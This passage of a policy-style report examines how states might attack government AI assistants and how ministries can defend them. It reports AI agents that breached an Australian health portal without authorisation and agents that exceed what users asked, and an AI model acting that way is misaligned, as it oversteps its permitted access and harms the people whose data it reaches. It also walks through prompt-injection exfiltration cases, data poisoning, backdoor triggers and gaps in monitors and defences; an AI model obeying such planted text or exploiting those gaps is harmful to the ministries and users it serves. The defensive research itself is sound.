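In Australia the agents did get into a government website. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an OpenAI agent had "infiltrated" a public health website (ABC News, *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says*, 2026). Smalley and Greig (*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026) report that the site was a Medicare data portal containing private information, and that the agents did not reach individuals' medical records. The breach happened in June, and OpenAI learned of it in mid-August. It told Medicare on 10 September, in an email to a general inbox, and has apologised for the delay.

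An Australian investigator who had found the breach in July would have seen an unknown intruder in a national health portal and presumably no ransom demand, so espionage would have been a reasonable first guess. The American and Canadian cases could have misled people in other ways. The agents sent many of their requests through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive, so the victims' logs may have pointed to Portugal. According to Bot Mutiny, someone also made automated attempts to reach the editing pages of a US Navy history site between 23 April and 18 May. That looks like preparation for sabotage to anyone who sees only the web address.

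A state can exploit this confusion. Its hackers could add an "oai" tag to their requests, or blame a runaway agent if caught. A developer can check such a story against its own records, but this can be a huge job. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day reviewing 50 petabytes of records for unintended agent activity. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on its own computers, there may be no outside records to check.

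None of these incidents was an attack on government AI, because the websites would have received the same requests even if the agencies had owned no AI systems.

### What ordinary hacking delivered in 2026

On 23 July 2026, 16 national cybersecurity agencies described a campaign by Laundry Bear, a group they call Russian state-supported. The group sent emails that exploited a flaw in Zimbra, a mail system some governments use. The victim only had to view the message in a vulnerable version of the webmail page (Palmer, 2026, *Russian Hackers Exploit New 'Zero-Click' Attack*). The attackers then tried to copy at least the last 90 days of mail, along with passwords and the session tokens that let them bypass two-step login.

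Laundry Bear's attack resembles EchoLeak, since both start with an email and need no click. But Laundry Bear's email contained code that the victim's browser would run, whereas an injected instruction only makes a model more likely to act as the attacker wants. The exploit should therefore work on nearly every unpatched server. It also has known victims, more than ten Western organisations according to *Russian hackers can steal government emails without victims clicking a link* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

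A patch fixes the Zimbra flaw completely, which no one can yet promise for prompt injection. Public exposure may also have hurt the Russian group. SC Media's *Russian hackers exploited Zimbra zero-day in espionage campaigns* (2026) cites the security company Proofpoint's finding that the activity stopped in February 2026, after researchers published the method. In July, however, the US Defense Department's cybercrime centre, DC3, still called the campaign active. Proofpoint and DC3 may have been watching different victims.

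The second case needed no software flaw. In July 2026, a group that Proofpoint calls TA419 wrote to American AI policy experts in the name of a former White House science official and a well-known economist. Otto (2026) reports in *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* that the first emails only invited the recipient to join an advisory committee or contribute to a report. Anyone who replied got a link to a fake Microsoft login page. The page passed the login to Microsoft's real systems and kept the resulting session, so two-step login did not protect the victim. In February, the group had posed as a senior Anthropic employee who wanted feedback on the military's use of Claude.

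The targets worked in AI, but the attack could have been used just as well against experts in another field. Proofpoint describes the group, TA419, as China-aligned but does not directly link it to the Chinese government. It has not named any targets or said whether the group got into an account, so the case is evidence of what such groups choose to try, but little evidence of how often they succeed.

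The third route is to automate the break-in. ARTEX, a free program released in the summer of 2026, takes a goal in plain language and has AI agents scan, attack and steal. It can run on almost any language model. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says that some intrusions went from first contact to privileged access in under three hours, and that people with little skill can use the program. Its traffic is noisy and may set off alarms, but the attack can be over before anyone responds.

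The FBI's second warning, on 5 December, says that attackers have used such tools since at least October against organisations that include government and law enforcement. It names no state. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the warning does not identify any of the groups or the American agencies they attacked. The FBI also warns that outsiders can hide prompts in emails and invoices that an organisation's AI tools read, but it does not report that anyone has done this.

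Private researchers have gone further. Red Code's *Chinese hackers use ARTEX AI in automated attacks against 200 orgs* (2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that Vapor Panda, a group it links to the Chinese state, attacked more than 200 organisations in 14 countries from 17 October. Arghire's *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* (2026) connects a separate set of ARTEX attacks to a China-linked group called Storm-0940. Companies name groups based on their own evidence, so Vapor Panda and Storm-0940 could overlap. But thieves also used ARTEX to steal the details of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial firms, so the tool's presence on a network is almost no evidence of who was using it.

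The scale of the damage is also less clear than it first looked. The FBI said in its November alert that one ARTEX operation had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers of a backup service. The version published six days later in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins.

### A state's options compared

No one has measured these methods side by side. The ratings below are rough judgements from the cases and experiments.

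| Method | Cost | Reliability | Stealth | Control | Deniability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for logins | Low | Moderate, as someone must take the bait | Moderate, as a stolen session resembles a normal one | High once inside | Moderate |
| Unknown software flaw | High | High until the patch | Good until discovery | High | Low if the group reuses code or servers |
| Automated intrusion | Low | Low per target, but with many targets | Poor | Moderate | Good, as many groups share the tools |
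| Prompt injection | Low, plus rehearsal | Low or unknown | Good if the assistant hides it | Low, as the attacker waits for retrieval | Good unless data leaves |
| Data poisoning | Moderate, with a long wait | Unknown for large commercial models | Very good | Very low | Very good |

Automated intrusion and prompt injection are closer in reliability than they might seem. CrowdStrike confirmed at least nine break-ins by Vapor Panda among more than 200 targets, or under 5%. The true rate may be higher, and this one is per target, not per attempt. Still, a state that accepts that success rate from ARTEX would not reject injection just because most messages fail.

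Lack of control is a bigger problem for the attacker. A hacker inside a mailbox can look around and change plans, but someone who poisons web text cannot choose which models are trained on it, and the attacker's own ministries may end up using one of them.

How a state weighs these things depends on what it loses if someone catches it. If *p* is the chance of success, *V* the value of the prize, *c* the cost of the attack, *d* the chance of exposure and *L* the loss from exposure, an attack is worth

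*pV* − *c* − *dL*

Suppose the competing bids for the port contract are worth 100 to a state. An ordinary break-in costs 5, succeeds 60% of the time and has a 50% chance of exposure. An injection costs 2, succeeds 20% of the time and has a 5% chance of exposure. If the harm from exposure is 40, the break-in is worth 35 on average and the injection 16. The injection becomes the better choice only when that harm exceeds about 82. These invented figures suggest that injection would appeal most to a state with a lot to lose from exposure, for instance one spying on an ally. A state already under sanctions for hacking may not care much about one more accusation.

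### Why a state might not bother

The sceptical case is largely that ordinary hacking still works. CircleID's *Chinese Hackers Had Access to Canadian Government Systems for Years, Report Reveals* summarises a Canadian assessment that Chinese state hackers had been inside various government networks over five years. An intelligence service with that access can read the files directly and doesn't need to manipulate an AI assistant into fetching them. Todd's *FBI ARTEX Alert* points out that even the ARTEX attackers, who had AI agents, often got in through access that organisations had already granted.

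Prompt injection is also hard to rely on for an officer who has to promise results. The text may never reach the model, the supplier may change the product overnight, and a failed attempt leaves a copy of the text in the target ministry's mailbox. The two clearest attempts by state-linked groups, macOS.Gaslight and GuardBreaker, used hidden text only to protect ordinary malware from inspection.

Some security experts think fears about AI in general go beyond the evidence. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who calls a prediction that AI agents could take over the internet "not a credible warning" because it doesn't explain how the attack would work, last or escape the police. Martin was talking about AI as the attacker, but the same test is useful for claims about AI as the target. EchoLeak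 meets the first requirement, since researchers showed how every step of the attack works. The scenario in which a backdoor lies dormant in a military model until a crisis still has several steps missing.

### Why few known cases may not mean few attacks

The reply is that assistants can now act as well as produce text. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, which agencies from five countries issued, covers systems that plan, decide and act without a person stepping in. An injected sentence that could once distort a summary can now make an assistant send a file or change a payment record. In the formula above, *V* grows with every permission a ministry gives its agent, even if *p* stays the same.

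The small number of cases is also weaker evidence than it looks. If states have made *k* attacks and the public learns of each one with probability *q*, the chance of no public case is

(1 − *q*)^*k*

With 20 attacks and a 10% chance of hearing about each, the chance of hearing about none of them is about 12%. With a 50% chance of hearing about each, it is less than one in a million. Nobody knows *q* for attacks on government assistants, but it is probably low. Varonis found that a planted memory in Copilot left no log entry that security software would flag, and an official who reads a slanted summary has little reason to report it. Even Laundry Bear's exploit, which ran code and stole mail in bulk, went without a public explanation for a long time. The group began using it around May 2025, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and Security Management's *No Click Necessary* describes the advisory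 of July 2026 as the first direct link to Russian state-supported hackers.

Poisoning may also take longer to work. If a state planted text in 2025 for use in a crisis, neither the state nor its victims would have seen any effects yet. This makes the argument hard to disprove, which is a reason not to rely on it much.

A state can combine AI attacks with ordinary hacking. The suspected North Korean group that altered Claude Code settings had first broken in by ordinary means. An intruder with a stolen government mailbox could send a prompt injection from a real colleague's address, which would get past any rule that treats internal mail as safe.

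### Evidence that would favour either side

The best evidence for the sceptics would come from agencies that keep full logs of what their AI assistants read. If several of these agencies searched their logs for known injection methods over two or three years and found only pranks and criminal attacks, while state groups kept phishing their staff, the low number of cases would begin to support the sceptics' view. Leaked plans from a state hacking unit that ignored AI assistants would also support it, much as the Social Design Agency's documents established that Russian propagandists do want to reach chatbots.

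The strongest evidence of a state attack on an AI system would be a log showing that an outsider's email changed what a government assistant did, with the stolen data going to a server that a known group had used before. Suppliers may see signs of an attack earlier. If a group rehearses on its own Copilot subscription, Microsoft has records of the failed attempts and could catch a state preparing a prompt injection before any ministry received it. To trace data poisoning, investigators would look for one odd phrase repeated across unrelated websites, posted from accounts they could tie to a known group, and then check whether a model trained on those pages reacted to it.

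## Technical defences against injection and workflow manipulation

A ministry can stop a planted instruction from doing harm without knowing who planted it. Some defences are designed to keep the model from following the instruction, while others limit the damage if the model follows it anyway.

### Training, marking and screening

Developers train models to give the operator's and user's instructions more weight than text that arrives through a tool. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), an overview of the field, concludes that this reduces the risk of injection without removing it.

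Newer models resist injection much better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) ran 949 attacks on each of five models in a version of AgentDojo, a public benchmark that simulates office, banking, travel and chat tasks. With no other defence, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that a rate of zero does not mean a model is immune, since contestants in the Gray Swan competition succeeded against every model they faced. A low rate can also mean that a model is too weak to carry out the attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had a rate of 2.1% but completed only 27.8% of ordinary tasks.

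The software around the model can also mark untrusted text, for example by putting a distinctive string of symbols before and after each email. An attacker who knows the string can write a false ending and continue as if outside the email. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, therefore picked the markers at random for each request. If there are *n* possible markers, and an attack with the wrong marker still works with probability *P*, the attacker's chance of success is

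1/*n* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *P*

With 100 markers and a *P* of 5%, this comes to 5.95%. Using 1,000 markers would lower it only to about 5.1%, because the model sometimes follows instructions in text that stays inside the markers.

A third option is a classifier, a smaller model that reads incoming text first and stops the task if it detects an injected command. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with marking on AgentDojo, using an agent built on GPT-4o. Only one of the seven attack styles did much damage to the undefended agent, succeeding 45.1% of the time. Marking cut that rate to 0.3%, and a classifier cut it to 3.6%. But with no attack present, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 85.0% to 62.5% with marking and to 40.0% with the classifier. On another model, GLM-4.7, marking lowered completion by only 2.5 percentage points, while the classifier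 still lowered it by 37.5. Such a classifier might do even worse in a procurement office, since tender rules and bids are full of legitimate commands.

### A second model that checks each action

Ying and colleagues' defence, AgentVisor, puts a second model between the agent and its tools. Suppose an official asks the trade ministry's agent to summarise a bid, and the bid contains hidden instructions to forward the rival bids. The agent follows them and writes a call to the mail tool.

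The checking model receives the ministry's standing instructions, the official's request, the proposed call and a short record of earlier steps, but not the bid. It checks whether this assistant should be using the mail tool, whether forwarding serves the official's request, and whether details such as the recipient match what the official specified. The official's request for a summary doesn't justify forwarding, so the call fails the check.

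The checking model sends the agent a description of the problem, and the agent gets one chance to write a better tool call. Without this retry, blocking a bad call often ends the official's task as well. In a test, the agent completed 66.7% of its users' tasks under attack with the retry and 13.3% without it.

AgentVisor cut the success rate of one attack style from 45.1% to 0.7%. The agent completed 85.0% of ordinary tasks with or without it, and Ying and colleagues found that completion under that attack rose from 57.7% to 63.8%. With AgentVisor, an average task took about 9 seconds instead of 6.5. These results are good, but they come from hand-written attacks on a model from 2024. The software also runs the agent's revised call without checking it again, which leaves a gap in the defence.

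### Combining defences

No single defence is complete, so it makes sense to combine several. *DEFENSE COMPOSER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 defences on AgentDojo, alone and in combinations of up to four. There were 66 configurations, including one with no defence. Each went through 40 ordinary runs and 240 attacked runs, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model. The researchers also wrote attacks tailored to three of the combinations.

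| Defences | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Tailored attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 14–44%, depending on the set | 80.0% |
| Marking, plus a restricted set of tools | 0.4% | 8.0% | 77.5% |
| Checking actions, plus removing commands from tool results | 0.0% | 11.0% | 50.0% |
| Marking, checking actions and two kinds of text cleaning | 0.0% | 8.0% | 5.0% |

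Attackers who adapt to a defence succeed far more often than tests with fixed attacks suggest. The combination of four defences appeared perfect against fixed attacks, but the agent using it completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks. Against tailored attacks, the combination was no safer than marking with restricted tools. Marking with restricted tools also used 40% fewer tokens than the undefended agent.

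Chen and colleagues traced 30 of the 38 failed tasks to conflicts between the four defences. In one case, the marking software added symbols to the file number "3", so the next tool looked for a file that did not exist. Repairing one handoff between the defences raised the share of completed tasks from 5% to 35%. A coding agent given rules drawn from similar repairs then corrected six other combinations of defences, which completed all their ordinary tasks with no successful attacks. That result rests on eight tasks and fixed attacks, so it is weak evidence of protection against a determined opponent.

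A ministry should therefore test the exact combination it plans to run and measure how much ordinary work the assistant still completes, because an assistant that does nothing would also have an attack success rate of zero.

### Three permissions that are dangerous together

Restricting the agent's tools is an example of least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. An agent that summarises files needs to read them, but it doesn't need to send messages, delete files or make payments. If it has no mail tool, it cannot email a bid to anyone, even if the bid contains instructions to do so.

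An outsider can steal data through an assistant only if the assistant has three permissions at once: access to private data, exposure to text the outsider can influence, and a way to send data out. The three-permission rule is to withhold at least one of them.

In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked a group of agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, a workplace chat service. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address too, and the agents followed it. The theft required a combination of the planted instruction, applicant details worth stealing, and an email tool to send them out.

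The trade ministry's assistant has all three permissions. It has to read strangers' bids to do its job, and it could hardly compare them without access to the shared drive, so the permission to remove is the ability to send data out. The assistant could still draft replies, but an official would have to send them.

Data can still leave the assistant after the mail tool is removed. In EchoLeak and ReLeak, it left Microsoft's Copilot through image URLs, links in saved files and code that reached an outside server. The ministry would have to block all of these routes and stop the assistant from opening web pages, because a page's URL can also carry stolen text. The network should enforce the blocks, since a manipulated model can ignore an instruction not to send data.

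The office would probably miss web access most. An official who wanted background on an unknown shipping company would have to search separately, or use another assistant that can browse but cannot open the shared drive. Sending replies by hand also takes time, and if officials send drafts without reading them, an attacker can again use the replies to get data out.

The rule covers only theft. An assistant that cannot send anything can still write a slanted summary, or mark a rival's bid as withdrawn if it can edit the register. The ministry can prevent such edits by giving the assistant read-only access to the register.

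### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Some agents are of little use without all three permissions. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) is meant to make such agents safe by separating the model that plans from the model that reads. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail.

The planner sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, but nothing from outside. Suppose an official writes, "Answer Harbour Ltd's question about the port tender." The planner turns this into a short program:

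1. Fetch the latest email from Harbour Ltd.
2. Fetch the tender files.
3. Ask the reader to write an answer from the email and the files.
4. Send the answer to the address that the email came from.

The planner has to write the whole program before any model reads the email. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the steps. It gives the email and files to the reader, a model with no tools, which may return only the kind of data the program specifies, such as a date, an address or a piece of text. The interpreter stores the result without showing it to the planner. If the email contains a hidden instruction to delete the tender files, the reader may write something odd, but it cannot delete anything or add a step to the program.

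This separation does not protect the content of the answer. Suppose the tender files include a rival's price, and hidden text instructs the reader to quote it. The plan already has a step that sends the answer, so the system discloses the price without any change to the plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) demonstrates a leak of this kind with private notes.

CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. New values inherit the labels of the material behind them. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that allows or denies the call. If an answer draws on *k* documents, and *Rᵢ* is the set of people who may read document *i*, a policy for outgoing mail could allow a recipient *r* only if

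*r* ∈ *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *Rₖ*

Harbour may read its own email but not its rival's bid, so it is outside this set and the interpreter does not send it the answer. The theft fails even though the reader followed the attacker's instructions. The check also works if the attacker changes only the address. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) gives the example of a policy that stops a confidential document from being sent to an unauthorised address that the reader took from a planted text.

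Some information can still leak through the plan's structure. If a plan sends one reply when a secret figure is above a limit and another when it is below, the recipient can tell from the reply which side of the limit the figure is on. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to close this channel by labelling everything that depends on such a choice.

### What CaMeL costs

The interpreter would also block an honest answer to Harbour written from the same files, because the labels record what the reader received without showing whether the reader used it. The planner could avoid this by fetching only the public tender rules, but it would have to determine in advance that those were enough.

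Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, without any attacks, and it completed 49. In 22 tasks, the plan did not do what the user wanted, and the security policies blocked at least 17 harmless plans. Chen and colleagues found a larger loss with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which completed 30% of ordinary tasks with CaMeL and 80% without it. CaMeL also used nearly five times as many tokens.

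On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The drop was smaller, at 13.4 points, for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers ran CaMeL without security policies, so these figures do not include failures that would occur when a policy blocked a task. Most failures came from tasks where the agent needed to see data before it could decide what to do next. For example, an official could not ask such an assistant to "deal with whatever the bidders want", because the planner would have to read the bidders' emails to write the plan.

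CaMeL can also fail when agents pass work to each other. In the job-applicant experiment, each agent ran CaMeL with no policies. The coordinating agent handled the database text safely as data, but then pasted it into a request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions and planned the extra email. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving the agents separate channels for instructions and data. Across their five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels.

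Most of that improvement came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 had withstood every attack without CaMeL, so the benchmark could show only CaMeL's drawbacks for that model. The argument for using CaMeL anyway is that its protection does not depend on the model recognising a new attack. That protection is probably worth a loss of usefulness in an agent that pays grants, but the loss is harder to justify in one that only drafts summaries.

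### False data that contains no instruction

Training and screening do little against forged records, which contain no commands. Fixing the plan in advance is not much better, because a correct plan can still use a false value. Choi and colleagues found that fixing the plan lowered the success rate of such forgeries only from 49.1% to 40.7%.

Rules about which values each tool may receive were more effective, cutting the rate to 22.2%. The agent still completed 81.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without the rules. Adding to each field name a random code that an outsider cannot guess cut the rate to 28.7% and reduced task completion slightly less. Stripping brackets and quotation marks from untrusted text stopped nearly all forgeries in a common data format, but it also damaged web addresses and file paths, and the models' accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81–85% to 68–72%.

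The strict tracking in CaMeL's strict mode stopped every forgery, but it also stopped the agent from completing more than half of its ordinary tasks. AgentVisor's published tests used injected commands. AgentVisor would probably miss a false account number if the official had asked the assistant only to pay an invoice, since the payment would match the request.

Even perfect tracking shows only where a value came from. If someone files false ownership papers with the company register, CaMeL will correctly label the owner's name as coming from the register, and a policy that treats the register as a trusted source will accept it. To detect the false entry, the ministry has to check it against an independent source or have a person investigate.

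### What an approver has to see

A person who approves an agent's actions can also make mistakes, and the design of the approval screen affects how often. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Planted text leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, because the problem arose several steps earlier.

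The researchers had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original restriction and a full log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
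| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last screen shows the user's restriction verbatim, along with the exact file and recipient. It also describes the combined effect in plain words, with links to the supporting steps: the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and approval would send it to the auditor. All these facts come from a separate recorder, so a deceived agent cannot pass its own mistaken account to the approver.

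Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Whether organising it helped further is uncertain: the adjusted estimate is 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

Even on the best screen, people approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests. If an attacker gets ten such requests in front of approvers, and each independently has that chance of approval, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.758¹⁰, or about 94%. Hossain and colleagues also used the monitoring software behind this screen to block actions automatically. For one agent, this cut the share of runs with an unsafe action from 43.3% to 5.0%. Where a ministry can write a restriction as a rule, software should enforce it, and people should judge the cases that no rule covers.

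### Which actions need approval

Developers increasingly require human approval only for consequential actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Operator, a browsing agent, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. Operator also required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and it refused some high-risk tasks. Microsoft has argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should be referred to a person.

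For the trade ministry, actions needing approval would include messages to outsiders, payments, deletions and changes to who may open a file. Searching and drafting would not need approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that the approval prompt also show whether the action can be undone. Staff could easily move a misplaced file back, for example, but could not recall a bid sent to a rival.

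An agent must not be able to skip a required approval. CaMeLoT, the extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks a plan against rules before any step runs. One rule requires the agent to request approval from the incident team before it cuts a computer off from the network. In a test, the user said time was short and told the agent to skip approval, and CaMeLoT rejected the resulting plan. The rule checks only that the plan includes a request for approval before that step, so the approval tool has to stop the plan if the team refuses.

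### How volume wears approval down

People who approve many requests may gradually stop examining them. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 programmers who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so a general increase in leniency does not explain the rise. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify more approvals, but the drop in comments suggests that reviewers were also looking less closely.

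Some users stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without making its effect clear. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to exploit this fatigue by triggering many harmless approval requests before a harmful one.

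*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people with no software background supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who set their own rules in advance blocked fewer of those seven than people who approved every action individually, by about 20 percentage points. Those who set rules had mostly chosen "ask me" over "never", and then said yes when the agent asked.

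A ministry could have its security staff write the "never" rules for everyone, which would also reduce the number of approval requests. For the requests that remain, Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person check any long run of approvals by the same reviewer.

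## Checks on data, models and suppliers, and the government rules behind them

An approval screen shows what an agent is about to do, but not whether someone tampered with the data used to build its model. To guard against poisoning, a ministry has to check data and models before using them, and its suppliers hold much of the information needed for those checks.

### Recording where data came from

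If the trade ministry wants to fine-tune a model on its ten years of procurement files, it should first record who supplied each file, when it arrived and what anyone has changed since. The National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), co-written with five other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, recommends keeping this record in an append-only ledger, where staff can add entries but cannot alter old ones. If the ministry later learns that a contractor doctored some files, staff can use the ledger to find what else that contractor supplied and which models were trained on its files.

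The ledger can accurately record where a file came from, but it cannot show whether the contents are true, because a genuine supplier can send a false document.

Web pages are harder to track, because they have no trusted curator and no original version to compare with. The agencies suggest looking for consensus, for example by accepting a picture's caption only if the picture appears with the same caption on many websites. That would stop an attacker who controls a few pages, but it would do much less against the Pravda network, which posts the same story on dozens of sites, unless the developer knows that the sites are connected. The agencies also advise organisations that cannot check web-crawled data to avoid it. A ministry can follow that advice for its own training data, but almost any language model it buys will already have been trained on web data.

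### Hashes and signatures

A file's hash, or digital fingerprint, changes if even one character of the file does. The ministry can store each file's hash on arrival and recalculate it before training. An intruder who can replace the stored hash as well as the file would defeat this check, so the supplier also signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key *K* can then test a file *F* and its signature *s*:

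verify(*K*, hash(*F*), *s*) = true or false

"True" means that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file, but the file may still be poisoned. A supplier who unknowingly signs a poisoned dataset produces a valid signature. So does a dishonest employee with access to the key, although in that case investigators know which key was used.

The National Security Agency and its partners want the original data signed, and every later revision signed by the person who made it. If the training database fails its certificate check, the developer should abort the training run and audit the whole database. These checks catch tampering in storage or during a download, including the swapped pictures that made LAION vulnerable. They don't catch a false Wikipedia edit made just before a snapshot, because the edit would already be in the data when it was hashed. To counter such edits, the agencies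 recommend copying articles in random order, or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them. They concede that reviewers may still miss subtle changes.

### Filtering the data

Filtering is meant to find data that was poisoned from the start. NIST, the American standards agency, describes several methods in its classification of attacks on machine learning (2025). One compares a model's accuracy with and without a given sample, and discards the sample if it lowers accuracy. Others group similar samples and look for any that don't fit.

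These methods work best when the attacker controls a large share of the data, and less well against small amounts of carefully made poison. A filter would treat the low-risk ratings in the trade ministry's doctored files as accurate information about the companies. NIST cites research showing that defenders cannot distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without assuming something about the attack.

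The National Security Agency calls filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor". Its guidance also suggests adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned data, so that the model "forgets" the poison. The 250-document experiment later cast doubt on this method, so a ministry should not rely on it.

The guidance also tells operators that a slow decline in accuracy is probably drift, the ordinary change in incoming data over time, while an abrupt decline suggests an attack. Operators who followed this rule would catch crude poisoning but miss a dormant backdoor or the effect of the doctored procurement files. The ministry would be more likely to detect the effect of the doctored files if it tracked accuracy separately for small groups of cases, such as companies with the same owner.

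### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

If a ministry downloads an open-weight model, it has the parameters but usually not the training data. The best-documented scanner for this situation comes from Microsoft. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they learned from. The scanner works in four steps:

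1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it write. It does this with 510 different settings, in the hope that some of the output will reproduce poisoned examples.
2. It searches the output for strings that keep recurring.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions, measures how the model reacts and keeps the ten most suspicious strings.
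4. It tests whether any of the ten causes a large change in the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. For a candidate string *x*, it is the average over several questions of

γ*A* + δ*E* + ζ*D*

where *A* is how much the model draws on *x* while processing the rest of the question, *E* is how uncertain the model is about each next token, and *D* is how likely its normal answer remains. The Greek letters are weights. All three tend to fall when *x* is a real trigger, because the model largely ignores the question and moves towards the behaviour the attacker trained. A low score is therefore suspicious.

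The scanner found 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. On a harder task, where the trigger made a model write insecure code, it found a working trigger in five of six models. It often doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of the trigger can be enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

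Other researchers published two more tests in November 2026. One comes from *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, which the table shortens to *Weight-Space Backdoors*, and the other comes from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*.

| Test | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed sentence | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, corrected version | All, in a run with 50 suspect models | 0 of 6 |
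| *Weight-Space Backdoors*, first eight models | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5, as "suspicious" |

The second test looks for unusual patterns in how fine-tuning changed a model's parameters. Before its developers corrected it, the test flagged two clean models only because they had been trained at a slower rate. It also needs clean models for comparison, and for one model family the threshold was based on only one. The third scanner gave the backdoored models a different verdict from the clean ones, but it did not clear any model, so someone would still have to investigate them all.

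All these samples are small. Even if Microsoft's scanner wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, it would have about a 5% chance of correctly clearing 13 in a row. False alarms matter because backdoored models are presumably rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 public models have a backdoor, and a scanner finds 88% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It would flag about 9 backdoored models and 100 clean ones, so a flagged model would have about an 8% chance of being backdoored. A flag is therefore a reason to examine a model more closely, but weak grounds for accusing its developer.

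A clean result does not rule out a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion parameters and assumed that the attacker had planted the backdoor during fine-tuning. Poisoned web data picked up during pre-training may leave a fainter trace. Their method also requires the model's files, so a ministry cannot run it on a model it rents over the internet. It mainly searches for fixed phrases, but an attacker could use a broader trigger or train the model to ignore phrases that almost match the trigger.

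*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 short texts that the model wrote unprompted was related to the backdoor. The researchers used plain sampling and skipped the rest of Microsoft's procedure, so they did not test the scanner itself, but the result suggests that some backdoors leak very little.

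A backdoor may be easier to catch as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises work on models built for the experiment, in which a simple detector reading a model's internal activity separated triggered from normal behaviour almost perfectly without being given the trigger. The paper also notes that Microsoft's scanner does not inspect an agent's memory or the software around the model, so it would miss a planted memory of the kind researchers put into Copilot.

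### Keeping a clean version to return to

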